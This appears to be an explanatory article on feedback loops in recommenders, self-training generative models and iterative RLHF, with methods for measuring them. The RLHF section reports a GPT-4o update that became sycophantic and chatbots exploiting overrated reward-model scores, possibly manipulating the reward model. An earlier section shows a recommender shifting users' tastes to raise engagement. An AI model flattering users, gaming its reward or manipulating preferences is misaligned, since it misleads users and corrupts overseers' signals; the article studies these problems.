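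Psychologists have found that repeated exposure can lead to either amplification or boredom. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes mere exposure, the tendency to like familiar things more, and hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to pleasures and return to an earlier level of satisfaction. It reports that each additional exposure raised liking by 0.2 points on average on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. At 0.2 points per exposure, a neutral viewer would reach the top of the scale after 15 exposures, so the effect must weaken at some point. An operator cannot assume that either amplification or boredom will be stronger, and which one is may differ between a song's third play and its hundredth.

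### What experiments on people have found

Experiments show clearly that displayed predictions change people's ratings. The evidence that recommendations change lasting tastes is much weaker.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized experiments in which participants saw a predicted star rating that researchers had shifted up or down, then gave their own rating. Raising or lowering the displayed prediction by one star moved participants' ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when participants had just watched the show they were rating. In other experiments, participants listened to song samples and named the price they would pay. One extra star in the displayed prediction raised that price by almost 20%.

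The same review reports that showing participants a list of recommended items without predicted ratings had no discernible effect on their own ratings. The displayed predicted rating therefore seems to cause most or all of the bias, and there is no sign that a recommendation by itself immediately makes people like an item more. Few studies have tested whether the bias lasts for a day, a week or a month, so these experiments cannot show whether participants underwent the lasting changes in taste that the models assume.

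An operator can avoid much of this bias by not showing predicted ratings. One that has to show them can reduce the bias by using graphics instead of numbers, although none of the seven designs the researchers tested removed it.

Kalimeris and colleagues ran a field experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users who were shown borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow, in more than 25% of their videos over a week. They cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for 37,000 of these users and left them unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

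The experiment measured exposure and engagement but not taste. Its result also fits poorly with the idea that the users had come to want these videos, since removing videos people want should reduce their engagement. The system may have overestimated the users' interest, or they may have grown tired of the content.

Barlacchi and colleagues cite two other field studies. A large 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, while a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues found that chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. The two findings are compatible, because people can see more extreme content without changing their views, at least for a while.

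### Simulations of repeated retraining

A model looks more accurate than it is when viewers' ratings move toward its predictions. Suppose viewers would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the model predicts 4. With a feedback strength of 0.35, they give it 3.35, so the model appears to be wrong by 0.65 stars instead of 1. For a single film, retraining would correct the error quickly. The next model would predict 3.35, and new viewers would give the film about 3.12.

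The error can last longer when a model uses ratings of some films to predict ratings of others, and when its predictions determine which films people watch and rate. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024) simulated this process over time in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*. Biased ratings made later predictions significantly less accurate, and users consumed less relevant and less varied items. A large bias did disproportionately more damage than a small one. The damage was worse for less popular items and for items with less distinctive content.

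Zhou and colleagues also found that an operator is unlikely to remove the bias using past ratings alone. Their two methods use additional information that platforms can collect, such as the displayed prediction. If an operator knows that viewers saw a prediction of 4 and that the feedback strength is 0.35, it can recover the unbiased rating as (3.35 − 0.35 × 4) / 0.65 = 3. This correction uses an average effect, so it would be less reliable for individual users.

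Barlacchi and colleagues ran two-year simulations in which a recommended item can become a habit, which resembles a taste more than a biased rating does. The study compared eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm.

The results depended heavily on the recommender and the market. On Amazon, the recommender that concentrated purchases most raised their Gini coefficient from 0.71 when users ignored its recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. This coefficient is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if a few items account for all sales. When users took 80% of their choices from this recommender instead of 20%, coffee purchases rose by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%. With the three recommenders that concentrated purchases most, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm,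 the overlap rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

The study's finding that individual variety declines over time is weaker evidence of narrowing tastes. The study measures variety by how evenly users spread their consumption across the items they have already consumed. By this measure, a listener who has played three different songs once each has the maximum variety, and replaying any of them lowers it. Because the counts accumulate, measured variety can fall even if the listener's taste never changes.

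Recommenders built on large language models may add their own errors to the feedback loop. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested three such systems on data about films, books and local businesses. They divided the later part of each data set into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that user had actually consumed. The researchers then added these recommendations to the training data as if the user had consumed them, and retrained the system.

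One of the systems used a language model to write the recommendations directly, and between 4% and 13% of the items it recommended were not in the catalogue. On the film data, its recall, the share of a user's real choices that it recommended, fell by up to 6.19% over the five periods. When the researchers replaced half of the added recommendations with items that users had really consumed, recall rose by 23.74%, because those items gave the system new information about its users that its own recommendations did not.

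Park and colleagues also argue that the system came to rely on its own earlier output. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that the language model paid most attention to was one that an earlier version had recommended. When half of the recent items were users' real choices, this share was 45% to 65%. However, the system would produce similar figures if it simply paid most attention to recent items, because recommendations made up all the recent items in the first case and half in the second.

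These simulations show how a feedback loop can distort data even when users' tastes stay the same. The users in *EchoTrace* accept whatever the system recommends, so they have no tastes that could change. An operator who sees users' choices narrow should therefore check for simpler causes before concluding that the service has changed what people want.

### Estimating and penalizing shifts

If recommendations change tastes, an operator would want to estimate the change before deploying a new recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this from existing logs.

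The operator first trains a model on what the service offered each user and what the user chose. The model estimates the user's current tastes from this history and predicts the next choice from those tastes, using an assumed rule for how users choose. The operator then simulates the new recommender, which offers some items. The model predicts a choice and adds it to the history, and the process repeats. The simulated histories show how tastes would change under the new recommender before anyone uses it. For this to work, the training data should come from several recommenders, because the new one will lead to histories that the old ones did not produce.

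The next step is to compare the predicted tastes with a baseline that the operator considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would develop if the service recommended items at random. They measure the shift by how much less the user would value the chosen items under the baseline tastes. In the earlier example, the listener's affinity for the song after three plays is 0.89 by current taste and 0.50 by original taste, so the shift is 0.39.

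Finally, the operator trains the recommender to score well under the current tastes and both baselines together. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users over ten recommendations. They compared a short-term recommender, which maximizes immediate engagement, with a long-term one, which uses reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement. The table shows the value of the chosen items under each set of tastes.

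| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy, but they ended up choosing items that had no value by their original tastes. The short-term recommender also shifted tastes, though less, so an operator cannot avoid the problem by optimizing only for the short term. The penalty largely prevented the shift but cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%.

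These figures come from training and testing on the true simulated users. When estimated with a model learned from logs, the unpenalized long-term recommender's value by original tastes was too high, at 1.28 instead of the true −0.08. The penalized version still had a higher estimate, and a penalized recommender trained entirely on the learned model reached a true value of 5.61 by original tastes, close to the 6.21 in the table.

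Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that certain tastes made their choices more predictable, which gave the long-term recommender an incentive to push users toward those tastes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that real recommenders manipulate people this way. The method also depends on an assumed rule for how users choose. An operator can partly test that rule, because in the experiment a wrong rule predicted choices less well.

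### Deciding which shifts are bad

Neither baseline separates good changes from bad ones. Treating original tastes as the standard penalizes every discovery, such as when a listener comes to love jazz through a recommendation. It also rewards a service for keeping people's tastes from changing, which Carroll and colleagues say they do not want.

The random baseline allows tastes to develop, but it isn't neutral either. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could consider the whole catalogue and choose freely how their tastes develop. Nobody can observe such people, so they use random recommendations as a substitute. But random recommendations reflect what the catalogue contains. If 90% of it is pop music, they will mostly show everyone pop, and the method will treat a move towards pop as natural.

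A change in a user's tastes may also affect how they judge that change, so their approval doesn't settle whether it was good. A listener who has come to love jazz will probably approve of the change, but so may a viewer whom a service has drawn into watching gambling streams every night. The viewer might have objected beforehand, and it isn't obvious whether the earlier or the later judgement should decide. Inferring tastes from clicks makes this harder, since clicks show what someone chooses at the moment and may miss what they want in the long run.

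Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large distance from the baselines as a reason to investigate, and accept that their penalty will block some harmless changes. How much of this blocking is acceptable depends on the subject. Large shifts in taste can be acceptable on a music service, while equally large shifts in political views or gambling would justify a stronger penalty and human review of what the recommender is doing.

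## Training generative models on the outputs users prefer

A generative model makes the items it offers, whereas a recommender selects them from a catalogue. Training the model on the outputs users prefer therefore changes which items it will make later. If a music generator learns from the tracks listeners save and few listeners save jazz, the next version produces less jazz, and listeners who might have saved some get fewer chances to do so.

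### How selection compounds

To model this curation, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* gives each output a weight,

weight = e^(sharpness × liking)

and assumes that the chance of a pick equals the output's share of the total weight on offer. Liking runs from −1 to 1, and sharpness measures how consistently users pick what they like more.

Suppose a generator produces dance, folk and jazz tracks in equal numbers, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If it offers two tracks at a time, users pick dance over folk two times in three and dance over jazz four times in five. Both tracks are dance in 1/9 of the pairs, and dance meets each of the other styles in 2/9 of them, so its share of the picks is

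1/9 + 2/9 × 2/3 + 2/9 × 4/5 = 44%

If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, 44% of its tracks are dance. Dance then appears in more pairs and is picked more often. With a very large number of tracks on offer, each style's new share is simply its old share multiplied by its weight, rescaled so that the shares total 100%.

| Round | Dance / folk / jazz, two tracks on offer | Dance / folk / jazz, very many on offer |
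|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 44% / 33% / 23% | 57% / 29% / 14% |
| 2 | 55% / 31% / 14% | 76% / 19% / 5% |
| 3 | 65% / 27% / 8% | 88% / 11% / 1% |
| 5 | 81% / 17% / 2% | 97% / 3% / 0.1% |

When users choose between two tracks, folk keeps its share in the first round because its wins over jazz offset its losses to dance. Its share then falls as jazz becomes rarer and folk has fewer such wins.

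Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) established the general result for fixed preferences in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A model trained on curated outputs can converge to producing only what users like best. This is useful if one answer is best, but on a music service, listeners who chose jazz over dance one time in five can end up with no jazz at all.

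Reference data, such as recordings by human musicians, limits this concentration. If half of every training set is reference data, divided equally between the styles, the version with very many tracks on offer settles at 54% dance, 26% folk and 20% jazz.

### When tastes follow the model

With fixed preferences, the winner is at least the style that users liked most to begin with. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* drops this assumption and lets tastes move towards whatever the model produces, much as tastes move towards recommended items in the models of the previous section:

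new taste = (1 − adaptation rate) × old taste + adaptation rate × average output

With three distinct styles, users' liking for each one moves towards its share of the output. As evidence for such drift, the paper cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. This only partly supports the assumption, because people can change their opinion without coming to prefer the assistant's writing.

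Suppose that sharpness is 5, very many tracks are on offer, and tastes adapt fully in every round, so that the liking for each style equals its current share. If the generator happens to start with 40% dance, 30% folk and 30% jazz, the share of dance rises to 52%, 82% and then 99% over the next three rounds. This happens even if nobody preferred dance beforehand, and folk would have taken over instead if it had started with 40%.

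The paper proves that without reference data, a mixture of outputs can last only if users like everything in it equally. It also proves that any output with distinct features can permanently displace all others. Once its share is large enough and users' tastes are close enough to it, the share of everything else shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round.

The paper proves that with enough reference data, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. In the example, making half of the training data an equal mix of real tracks is not enough, because dance settles at about 64% if it starts ahead, and folk would do the same. With 70% reference data, every style returns to a third, even if the generator starts by producing only dance.

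### Twenty rounds of image generation

The researchers tested the loop with a pretrained image generator and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images, and a simulated user with a sharpness of 5 selected 5,000 of them. The researchers then trained the model further on 5,000 images, which in some runs were a mix of selected images and reference data.

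When the simulated user preferred airplanes and there was no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output. With half reference data, airplanes levelled off at around 50%. When 90% of the training data was reference data from the original collection, which has equal numbers of each class, the classes stayed close to equal with either user.

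Other models behaved similarly. In each of three runs with a second image generator, 58% to 59% of the images showed airplanes after ten rounds, and the images became blurry. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained with a simulated reader who preferred sports, and after ten rounds over 90% of its articles were about sports.

The formula does not accurately predict how quickly the mix of classes changes. It predicts that airplanes would reach 94% after one round at a sharpness of 5, and would pass 90% within five rounds at a sharpness of 1, but in the experiment the classes were still nearly balanced at that lower sharpness. One likely reason is that a short round of further training moves a model only part of the way towards its new data.

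The main runs also provide little evidence about changing tastes, because the simulated user's taste moved only 1% of the remaining distance towards the model's output each round. After 20 rounds, the original taste still had 82% of the weight. In a run with a rate of 30%, airplanes took over more slowly. The user's taste first moved towards the model's output, which was still balanced, and this weakened the selection. The taste then returned to airplanes as they became more common.

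### Why the proof does not explain the stability

The proof of a single outcome requires

synthetic share × (4e^(2s) + 2e^(4s) + 4s × e^(4s)) < 1

where s is the sharpness and the synthetic share is the part of the training data that the model generated. At a sharpness of 5, the expression in brackets is about 10.7 billion. The proof therefore allows a synthetic share of only about one in ten billion, which is less than one image in a training set of 5,000. Even if users picked almost at random, the limit would be one sixth. The experiments used synthetic shares of 0.1 and, in a test of specially chosen reference data, 0.67.

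Simple arithmetic explains the balanced classes better. If 90% of the training data is an equal mix of ten classes, each class makes up at least 9% of the data, and no class can exceed 19%, even if users pick only that class. This holds at any sharpness and however tastes change, as long as the model reproduces the mix it is trained on.

These limits do not show that only one outcome is possible. A user who prefers airplanes could keep them near 19% while another user kept cats near 19%. Twenty rounds are too few to tell whether such differences disappear, because the two users' tastes have hardly changed by then.

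The proof that one class takes over doesn't match the experiment either. For classes with clearly distinct features, the proof requires the winning class to start with more than 87.5% of the output, but airplanes started with about 10%. The experiment is evidence that collapse happens under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

### Choosing what goes into the reference data

The same arithmetic gives an operator a way to protect particular kinds of output:

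minimum share of a class = reference share × class's share of the reference data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* generalizes this rule and uses it to find the cheapest reference data that keeps every protected class above its minimum. In the test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the output, although the simulated user preferred airplanes. The researchers set the cost of each real image at 25 to 30 for these four classes, 1 for airplanes and cars, and 11 to 16 for the rest. The last four columns of the table give each class's share of the output after 20 rounds.

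| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal mix | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mix costs a third less than the equal mix that met the target. It costs slightly more than the cheaper equal mix, but that mix missed the target for all four classes. The designed mix is also easy to construct by hand. Eight percent of 5,000 images is 400, and 400 real images of each protected class cost 44,000. The rest of the budget buys a few images of cars to fill the remaining places.

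The saving comes from leaving out classes such as birds, cats, deer and dogs, so nothing in the designed mix prevents them from disappearing. If all ten classes had to keep 8%, the reference share would have to be at least 80% and the saving would vanish. An operator who uses this method has to list everything worth keeping, including things few users would ask for today.

The guarantee also fails if the model doesn't reproduce its training mix. The researchers trained GPT-2 on news articles, 90% of which were reference data split equally among four topics. World news made up at least 22.5% of the training articles but only 12% of the model's output. When the researchers raised world news to at least 40% of the training data, it rose to 14% of the output, still short of the 15% target. The operator should measure the topics' shares of the output and adjust the reference data until those shares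 are high enough.

### When several models learn from each other

Generated images and texts often end up on the web, where other developers collect them for training. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs. They measure a model's alignment by the average reward its outputs earn from its own users. More curation improves alignment for a single model with fixed preferences, but can reduce it when there are two models.

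The most obvious reason is that the two models' users may want different things. Zhang and colleagues trained one image generator for users who prefer warm colours and another for users who prefer cool ones. Each model's training data was half curated and half real. They then added 2,000 curated images per round for the warm-colour model, which raised its curated share to 60%. This improved its alignment when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model. In the setting with a larger share, the extra curation made the model worse, because too many of the added images pulled it towards cool colours.

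Curation can also backfire when the curated data is good. Suppose each extra batch of curated tracks improves a music model's melodies by 1 point but adds 0.2 points of background hiss. The immediate gain is 0.8 points. If a second model learns from these tracks and its own output returns 90% of the hiss but none of the better melody, the hiss builds up to

0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2 points

and the model ends up 1 point worse than before. Zhang and colleagues derive a general formula for this effect. To predict the long-run change, an operator has to multiply the direction in which the curated data pushes the model by a matrix that describes how changes return through the other model. Their own numerical example does not demonstrate the effect, because with the numbers they chose the two models never settle. Their simulation of a larger system is better evidence. Under strong coupling,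 more curation for one model lowered the other's alignment, even though the curated data pushed the other model in a helpful direction.

A third experiment shows that an operator can miss the effect of curation by testing a model only on its own task. Two language models, one summarizing long articles and the other paraphrasing short texts, each trained only on data from the other. Each model's scores barely changed on its own task but improved on the other model's inputs.

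Real data helps here too. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two models settle if both train on enough of it. Each model's alignment then differs from that of a model trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share of its own training data.

### Ratings and reward models

Chatbot developers usually train on people's choices indirectly, through a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted rewards. Many developers repeat this process, retraining the reward model on comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers.

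In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The case concerns a single update, so it does not show how a feedback loop develops over many rounds.

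In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse repeated rounds of training a chatbot and retraining its reward model. The chatbot tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. It then produces more of them, and they dominate the comparisons the developer uses to retrain the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting decline alignment collapse.

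New comparisons can correct the scores of overrated answers if the reward model can represent what people want. In simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to do so, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training. A plausible explanation is that a simple reward model can correct its scores for one kind of answer only by misjudging another kind, and the chatbot then shifts toward the answers that are now overrated.

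Standard training treats the reward model as fixed while the chatbot learns. Gauthier and colleagues calculate what this leaves out, which is the effect of each answer on the reward model's later scores. Their practical correction, in its simplest form, is

corrected score = score − strength × (score − true quality) × sensitivity²

where sensitivity measures how much the score changes when the reward model's parameters change. Suppose strength × sensitivity² is 0.2. An answer with a score of 8 and a true quality of 5 drops to 7.4, while an answer with a score of 7.5 and a true quality of 8 rises to 7.6. The chatbot now learns from the better answer.

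Nobody knows the true quality in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate, which compares the scores that the last two versions of the reward model give to the same answer. If retraining lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated, so they penalize it.

The full formula favours any answer that would raise the reward model's scores for the chatbot's answers in general, which could lead the chatbot to manipulate the reward model. The practical correction avoids this by considering only how an answer affects its own score.

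They tested both corrections on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. In each of 500 steps, the chatbot generated eight answers and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model then judged the final chatbots' answers to 817 questions that often get false answers.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
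| Correction that uses the estimate | 242 | 201 | 374 |

Developers could use only the estimated correction, and its advantage is small. Nearly half of its comparisons ended in a tie, and it won 55% of the rest. A language model, rather than people, supplied the "true" preferences during training. Only the last layer of the reward model could learn, which probably made errors more persistent than they would be in a larger system. The corrections improved the answers under these conditions, but the test does not show that standard training had collapsed.

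### Instability without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and fit the chatbot directly to the comparisons. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study one of these, identity preference optimization. It keeps the new chatbot close to a reference model, which is an earlier chatbot and has nothing to do with reference data. The probability of each answer after training is proportional to

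probability under the reference model × e^(strength × average win rate)

An answer's average win rate is how often people prefer it to the alternatives in the comparisons, so it depends on how common each alternative is. Suppose people prefer answer A to both B and C 51% of the time, and prefer B to C 99% of the time. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, B has the highest average win rate and becomes the most likely answer, although people prefer A to B slightly more often than not. A has the highest rate only if C makes up less than about 2% of the alternatives.

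Further problems arise when developers repeat the training and update the reference model. Chen and colleagues let the new reference model be a blend of the latest chatbot and a fixed original. The refresh weight is the weight of the latest chatbot in this blend. If the comparisons always use the same alternatives and the original favours neither of two answers, the gap between them settles at

log of the odds = strength × difference in win rates / (1 − refresh weight)

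With a strength of 1 and a difference of 10 percentage points, a refresh weight of 0.9 leads to odds of 2.7 to 1, and a weight of 0.99 leads to odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the developer always uses the latest chatbot as the reference model, the odds grow without limit. A modest preference then removes nearly all variety, even though no single round of training looks extreme.

The chatbot may also never settle. People's preferences can form a cycle, for example if they prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone. Chen and colleagues prove that the chatbot can then keep shifting between the three answers. It always does so if the developer fully refreshes the reference model. If each answer beats the next 60% of the time and the refresh weight is 0.9, the chatbot settles when the strength multiplied by the share of alternatives that the latest chatbot generates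 is below about 1.15. It keeps shifting if this product exceeds about 7.5 and it starts near an even split. The proofs don't cover the range between these values.

To see how common these problems might be, Chen and colleagues computed preferences among sets of four answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. They kept 4,924 sets with a clear and consistent ranking and 118 with cycles, but they created many of the cycles themselves by judging each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality. The collapse onto one answer is therefore the more pressing concern. They then applied the formula 3,000 times to each set, without training a language model. A higher refresh weight or greater strength reduced variety in the ranked sets and caused larger swings in the cyclic ones. They also found both problems in direct preference optimization, a related method.

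### Choosing the data, the number of candidates and the checks

An operator can first set the smallest acceptable share for each kind of output. The sum of these shares is the smallest possible share of reference data. If a music service wants at least 10% folk, 10% jazz and 5% classical music, at least a quarter of its training data must be reference data, and a quarter is enough only if the reference data contains no other genres. A larger share is safer, because the model may not reproduce its training mix. The operator also needs to know where the reference data comes from, since recent web material may include other models' outputs. A collection that is never updated will also keep reflecting the styles of the year it was gathered.

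Offering users more candidates can strengthen or weaken selection, depending on why their picks differ. If all users have the same tastes and their picks differ only by chance, more candidates strengthen selection. In the airplane experiment, offering ten images had nearly the same effect as offering an unlimited number, while offering two slowed the takeover.

If users really have different tastes, offering more candidates can protect a minority taste. Suppose two thirds of listeners always pick dance when it is on offer and one third always pick folk. With two tracks on offer, folk listeners often see only dance and have to pick it, so folk eventually disappears. With four tracks, folk settles at about 19% of the output, and with ten, at almost a third. When folk is rare, its share grows only if the number of tracks on offer multiplied by the share of folk listeners exceeds 1. *Self-Consuming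 Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* leaves open how such mixed populations behave. An operator can find out whether users' tastes really differ by checking whether the same people keep picking the same kind of output.

If a reward model decides what enters the training data, human reviewers should regularly compare a sample of its highest-scoring outputs with ordinary ones. They should do the same for the outputs whose scores changed most in the last retraining. The reviewers should not be the users whose ratings trained the reward model, and they should judge qualities that ratings can miss, such as whether an answer corrects a user's mistake. If they disagree with the reward model more often after each round, a larger reward model is worth trying before a more complicated training method.

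## Measuring the feedback in a running system

To set a penalty or predict where retraining will lead, an operator needs to know its system's feedback strength, b, and how much of the change in its data comes from outside drift. Ordinary logs are rarely enough to estimate either, so the first step is to log more.

### Logging predictions

Training logs usually contain inputs and outcomes, such as a song's genre and how long people played it. The operator should also record what the deployed model predicted, because the prediction decided where the song appeared and so influenced the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the cost of ignoring this. Suppose an operator fits a model to data gathered under one deployed model and uses it to forecast outcomes under another. If outcomes respond linearly to predictions,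 the expected squared error rises by

b² × average squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions

With b = 0.5 and predictions that differ by 2 minutes, the error rises by 1, and more data from the old deployment does not reduce it.

Recording the predictions is necessary but often not enough to measure the feedback. A model normally gives the same prediction whenever it gets the same inputs, so the log doesn't show how listeners would have responded to a different one. Suppose each song has a quality score x, the model predicts 2x minutes, and people listen for 3x minutes. The data fits a stable signal of 3x with no feedback (b = 0), a stable signal of 2x with b = 0.5, and a stable signal of x with b = 1. If the service halved its predictions, people would listen for 3x, 2.5x or 2x minutes, respectively. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such data cannot determine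 which explanation is true without further assumptions.

They describe three situations in which logged predictions do reveal the effect. The simplest is when the predictions contain some randomness, so that similar songs get different predictions. Another is when the service acts on a cutoff, such as featuring songs with predictions above 3 minutes. Songs just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike except for their placement, so a jump in listening at the cutoff measures the effect of featuring a song. Extending that result to songs far from the cutoff requires assuming that placement adds the same amount to every song.

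The effect is also measurable when the model is more complicated than the relation between inputs and outcomes. If listening depends linearly on x but the predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the listening data must come from the predictions. Operators rarely know that the true relation is this simple, so this is the least dependable of the three.

In tests on census records with simulated responses, a model that took the logged prediction as an extra input transferred well to new deployments in each of these situations. In a run with none of them, the extra input increased the errors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such a model only to plan small changes to the deployed model.

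A useful log also contains the model version, any noise the operator added, and the items the service showed, with each item's position and the probability that the service would choose it. The analysis assumes that predictions change outcomes but not who uses the service, so the operator needs a separate record of when each user arrived and last visited.

### Estimating feedback strength from three successive models

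The cheapest estimate of b uses only models that the operator has already trained. In Hardt's linear model, each retraining changes a prediction by b / (1 + d) times the previous change, where d is the strength of the penalty. Therefore

b = (1 + d) × latest change / previous change

With many songs, the operator multiplies each song's two changes together, averages the products, and divides the result by the average of the squared previous changes.

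Suppose a song has a stable signal of 0.2, b is 0.9 and there is no penalty. If the first prediction is 0.2, retraining once gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, and retraining again gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.542. The prediction changes by 0.18 and then by 0.162. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.9, which equals b.

Outside drift distorts this estimate. If the stable signal rises by 0.02 each round, the predictions are 0.2, then 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40, then 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. Both changes are 0.20, so the estimate is 1.0 instead of 0.9, which wrongly implies that no stable point exists. If the signal stayed at 0.24, the predictions would settle at 0.24 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.4. If the signal instead falls by 0.02 each round, the estimate is about 0.78, and the operator would expect retraining to settle much sooner than it does.

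Waiting for more rounds doesn't help if the drift is steady. The predictions eventually rise by the same amount each round, so the ratio approaches 1 for any b between −1 and 1.

Sampling error also distorts the estimate, usually downwards. If chance makes the middle model's prediction too high, the previous change looks too large and the latest one too small. With b = 0.9, typical changes of 0.18 and typical sampling errors of 0.06, the estimate would be about 0.8. The distortion grows as retraining settles, because the real changes shrink while the sampling errors do not.

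The operator can estimate b separately for each song if songs do not affect one another. If they do, Hardt's method has to estimate a whole matrix, which requires the model to change in different ways over many rounds. A model with 100 parameters would need about 102 successive versions, or more than eight years of monthly retraining. The estimate from three models is therefore best used as a first look at a system with little outside drift.

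### Adding noise to predictions

A more reliable method is to change the predictions at random. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small amount of random noise to each live prediction and then test whether the model's next predictions depend on it. The noise is unrelated to anything else, so any such dependence must be feedback. Outside drift does not bias the result, because it affects items with positive and negative noise alike.

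In their basic analysis, the model's weights stay fixed and feedback arrives through its inputs, such as an item's click rate. Retraining complicates this, because a model that learns from many songs at once averages much of the noise away. An operator that retrains can instead regress listening time on the noise, and the slope is b. The precision follows the same rule as in Wager and colleagues' theorem:

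standard error = unexplained spread in listening / (spread of the noise × √number of songs)

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 minute for average listening times across 10,000 songs and 0.1 minutes for the noise. The standard error is then 1 / (0.1 × 100) = 0.1. An estimate of 0.9 would have a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.1, so the operator couldn't tell whether retraining settles at all. The operator can narrow the range by first subtracting the listening time expected from each song's original prediction. If this cuts the unexplained standard deviation to 0.3 minutes, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the range becomes about 0.84 to 0.96.

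More noise makes the estimate more precise, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that it also makes the live predictions worse. Doubling the noise halves the standard error but quadruples the squared error that the noise adds. In some fields, even a little noise is unacceptable. For example, a lender would have to vary interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation prevents.

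Wager and colleagues tried the method on logs from a search engine's classifier, using about 100,000 records and five simulated periods. They added artificial feedback to the data by rules that violated some of the method's assumptions, and the method still recovered the feedback's general shape. The pilot shows that the method can detect feedback of a realistic size, but it did not measure the search engine's actual feedback.

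Measurements made with added noise can also miss important kinds of feedback. In the earlier example of two songs competing for one slot, regressing each song's listening on its own noise gives 0.8, which suggests that retraining settles. The operator must also include the competing song's noise in the regression to find the effect of −0.4 that keeps retraining from settling.

Habits cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of slow habits, an operator who draws new noise every month would measure only the immediate feedback strength of about 0.6, not the long-run strength of 1.5. If the operator instead keeps each song's noise fixed and excludes the affected listening from training, the measured strength rises to about 1.18 after three months and 1.43 after six.

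### Randomizing users, exposure and release dates

To measure effects on people over months, the operator can vary what whole groups of users receive.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term holdout that keeps an old model | Combined effect of all later updates | Some users miss improvements, and engineers must maintain the old model |
| Random exposure to some items | How people respond to items the model would not have shown them | Some poor recommendations |
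| Staggered release | Effect of longer exposure, separate from outside drift | Slower release and several models to run |
| Separate users, items and training data | Effects that operate through retraining | Less data for each model |

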